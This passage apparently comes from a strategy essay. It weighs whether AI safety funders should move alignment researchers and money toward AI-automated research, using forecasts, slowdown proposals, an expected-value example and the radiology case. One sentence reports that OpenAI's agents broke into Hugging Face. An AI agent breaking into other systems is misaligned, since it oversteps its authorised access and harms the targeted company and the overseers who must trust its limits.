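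Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and by September they had scored about three times that.

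Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic, and most of the dates that tempt people to reallocate researchers and funding come from companies. The AI Futures Project was also too optimistic. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised their estimate to about 75%.

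Most of these forecasts concern things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue. Predicting FrontierMath scores well doesn't show that someone can predict when AI will replace a research team. The forecasts also change quickly. Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder who had cut junior places in response to a forecast like this could have seen it move by more than a year before the next cohort started.

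A technical delay of many years therefore looks unlikely for research that a computer can score. A delay of a year or two is plausible, because AI's performance on real work may lag behind its performance on benchmarks by about that much.

### A deliberate slowdown

Companies have already begun to slow down slightly. In November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

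Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimated the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors don't have to wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on the same group's modelling, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

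A delay of several years would probably need an international agreement. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. So a political delay of weeks or months is very likely, but a delay long enough to change anyone's staffing plans is much less likely.

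Even a long slowdown might not delay automated alignment research. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research to improve AI capabilities. The company could use the new model for alignment during the wait, so people who had built automation tools would get more use out of them. But if a government restricted all use of new models, safety research would also slow, and the field would need its human researchers for longer.

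### Automation that stops short of conceptual work

Current evidence points most clearly to uneven automation. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Designing evaluations is part of conceptual alignment work, and judging philosophical arguments is fairly close to it.

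A plausible reason for the gap is that AI progress has accelerated unevenly. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

Models are also improving at judgement. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The gap could close within a year or two, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A funder may not know how long the delay will last, even during it.

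### An illustrative decision

In a simple example with invented numbers, a field that has shifted produces 100 units of useful alignment research if automation arrives early and 40 if it arrives late. A field that has not shifted produces 80 units if automation is early and 70 if it is late. With these numbers, shifting produces more research on average only if early arrival is more than 60% likely.

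Let *p* be the probability of early arrival. The expected results are

shift: 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 60*p*

stay: 80*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p*

Compared with not shifting, shifting gains 20 if automation arrives early and loses 30 if it arrives late. The two options therefore have equal expected value at *p* = 30/(20 + 30) = 0.6, and shifting is better only if early arrival is more than 60% likely.

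Automation counts as "early" only if it covers every kind of work that the field has stopped doing. For instance, a funder might think that AI is 90% likely to automate empirical work on time and that, if it does, it has a 50% chance of automating conceptual work on time too. The chance of both is 45%. If a field that shifted everything still loses 30 when only the conceptual part is late, 45% is too low to justify the shift, even though the funder is confident about automation in general.

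Moving part of the field can do better than moving all or none of it, because funders can start with work that AI already does well, such as running benchmarks. Moving half the field might then achieve most of the gain, producing 95 if automation is early and 62 if it is late. If the field were uniform, moving half of it would give results halfway between the two extremes, which could never beat the better one.

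Making the shift reversible helps in a similar way. The field could shift fully but keep its mentors and stay in touch with people who leave. This takes some resources, so it might lower the result from 100 to 97 if automation arrives early, but raise it from 40 to 60 if automation arrives late.

| Choice | If early | If late | Expected at *p* = 40% | Expected at *p* = 60% | Expected at *p* = 80% |
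|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 80 | 70 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Shift fully | 100 | 40 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Shift half, easiest work first | 95 | 62 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 88.4 |
| Shift fully but reversibly | 97 | 60 | 74.8 | 82.2 | 89.6 |

The half shift is better than staying if the probability of early arrival is above about 35%, and the reversible shift is better than staying above about 37%. The full, irreversible shift is the best option in the table only above about 87%. Different numbers would change these thresholds, but a flexible plan would still have an advantage as long as keeping it flexible sacrificed little and automation might arrive either early or late.

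### Which moves are hard to undo

The forms of reallocation differ a great deal in how quickly a funder could reverse them. The times below are rough judgements.

| Move | How to reverse it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting more compute | Stop renting it | Weeks or months, unless a long contract prevents it |
| Moving researchers to automation tools | Move them back to their old projects | Months, if they have kept up with the subject |
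| Cutting junior places | Restore the places and wait for juniors to become senior | Four years or more |
| Letting senior researchers leave for AI companies | Persuade them to return, probably for less money | Unpredictable |
| Closing a foundational programme | Find new people, who must relearn what the old ones knew | Years, and it may fail |

Compute is the safest thing to spend more on, provided the money isn't taken from funding for junior researchers or small theory programmes. Moving a researcher for a fixed six months is much less risky than closing the project they left.

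Grants can also include an exit option, as Hobbhahn's stepped plan and the conditional part of Resolution's grant do. Funders could make cuts reversible too, for example by agreeing to restore fellowship places if AI still fails tests of conceptual work by a given date. They would have to set the money aside beforehand, because they might not be able to find it in a slump.

### Whether a late arrival leaves time to rebuild

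Supporters of a shift can reply that if AI can't do the research in 2028, dangerous AI may not arrive in 2028 either, and the field could use the extra years to hire and train people again.

This works only if the delay is longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake and correct it. If a funder expects automation in 2028 and accepts in 2029 that it will be late, juniors who start that year become senior in 2033, assuming the four years of training in the earlier staffing example. They would be too late if automation arrived in 2031, but they would have one year of senior work before it if it arrived in 2034, and seven years if it arrived in 2040.

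So the reply holds for long delays but not for delays of two to four years. The shorter delays look more plausible on current evidence, at least for technical reasons. The funder also wouldn't know in 2029 how long the delay would be. If automation always seemed to be a year away, training new people might never look worthwhile, even if the total delay came to six years.

Former staff and experienced outsiders could fill gaps sooner. Someone who left alignment for other technical work might need only a few months to catch up, so a funder who acted in 2029 could have them back by 2030.

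A negotiated slowdown would give the field its best chance to train new researchers, because everyone would know roughly how long it would last. A delay until 2040 would be long enough to train three successive groups of senior researchers, but the field would still need enough senior researchers at the start to teach them.

The reply doesn't work when automation is uneven. If capabilities research speeds up on schedule but conceptual research does not, the field gets no extra time.

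### When a slump delays AI and shrinks budgets

Rebuilding also takes money, and much of the money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. In September, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the AI companies' stock market listings to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on the companies' own valuations. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, relies on a Coefficient Giving grant.

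A slump could shrink donations to the field and also delay automation, because AI companies would have less money for computing power. If Anthropic's shares fell 80% from the offering price, the value of those its co-founders have pledged would drop from $112 billion to about $22 billion.

There have been small warnings. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* that OpenAI lowered its proposed valuation by $150 billion in October, to $1.25 trillion. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offering price of $83 in late November before recovering to almost $99. Both declines are far smaller than the 80% fall that Austin Chen asked grantmakers to consider.

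Commenters on Chen's questions disagreed about how much a crash would matter. One suggested that it might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. Another said that Anthropic employees seem to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but wasn't sure they were right. A third thought a crash would probably mean that AI was much further from improving itself, and asked whether China would stall too. Chen mostly agreed, but noted that a crash could have other causes, such as the US government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor.

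Chen's example is the main objection to the idea that a crash would make funding less important. Anthropic's shares could become almost worthless while another company went on building dangerous AI, and the safety field would then lose much of its money without gaining any time. If AI progress did stall, money would be less urgent, but the field would still need people to use the extra years. It might also hire good researchers that AI companies had laid off.

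The link also makes a shift harder to reverse. In the illustrative decision, the reversible shift produced 60 if automation was late, because the field could rehire people. If a slump prevented rehiring in half of the late cases, the average for those cases would fall to 50, halfway to the irreversible shift's 40. The shift would then need a 54% chance of early automation to beat staying, instead of 37%. But a field that had kept its staff would also struggle to pay them in a slump, so the true figure is probably between the two.

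Funders can protect themselves by selling some AI shares before they need the money, or by paying organisations several years in advance. If the Anthropic employees are right about the wider economy, buying other companies' shares would protect funders less than holding cash or government bonds.

### What happened to radiologists

A forecast about AI has led to calls to cut training before, in radiology. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

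US hospitals kept training radiologists, and demand grew. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay had risen 48% since 2015, to $520,000. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

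Becoming a radiologist in the US takes about five years after medical school. If programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, hospitals would have stopped getting new radiologists in 2022, when they still needed them. The lag in the staffing example is similar.

Hinton's forecast failed partly because he treated reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scans to order. When software makes it faster to read a scan, hospitals may order more scans and need just as many radiologists. The same could happen in alignment if agents make experiments easier to run and so create more results for people to interpret.

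But radiology is an imperfect guide to alignment research. Licensing rules, insurers and lawsuits all encourage hospitals to keep a doctor in charge, but an AI company doesn't need permission to let an agent do its alignment research. Patients also create a steady demand for radiologists, while demand for alignment researchers depends on a few funders and companies that can change their minds quickly. And the software of 2016 mostly recognised patterns in images, whereas today's agents plan, run and write up whole experiments.

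Radiology is a famous example because the forecast of automation was wrong, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. Telephone companies, for instance, were right to stop training switchboard operators. Radiology does show that impressive results on a profession's central task aren't enough to justify closing its training programmes.

### If automation comes sooner than planned

Not shifting researchers and funding can be just as serious a mistake. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish about four years afterwards. Resolution would still be hiring in 2027, since it expects to take two years to reach its full size. The field would have spent scarce mentoring time on people who never got to use what they had learned.

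People who trained for this work would lose out too. They might have turned down better-paid work or moved to another country for a career that lasted a few months. Funders who encourage thousands of people to start long training programmes are risking those people's time as well as their own money.

Unspent money would be another waste. A foundation that planned to spend $1 billion evenly over ten years would still have $900 million if automation arrived after one year. It could try to buy AI labour, but the best systems may not be for sale. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that AI companies already have internal models stronger than their public ones, and run them on far more computing power than outsiders have. If the most important decisions about alignment came within months, the money might be nearly useless by the time the foundation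 decided how to spend it.

The illustrative decision may understate this risk, because it assumes that a field that stays put still produces 80 when automation is early. If it produced only 50, because nobody had built the tools or tests that the new systems needed, shifting would gain 50 in the early case. The break-even chance would fall to

30/(50 + 30) = 37.5%

so the full shift would be worthwhile even if late arrival were the more likely outcome. Hobbhahn's argument for starting at once amounts to a claim that the early case looks more like this.

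Todd's scoring gives this error extra weight, since most people who were wrong about AI progress underestimated it. But some choices guard against both errors. A three-month fellowship with a good mentor wastes much less time than a five-year doctorate if automation is early, and it still brings people into the field if automation is late. Spending more this year on tests of conceptual work would also help either way, because developers will need those tests whenever automated researchers arrive.
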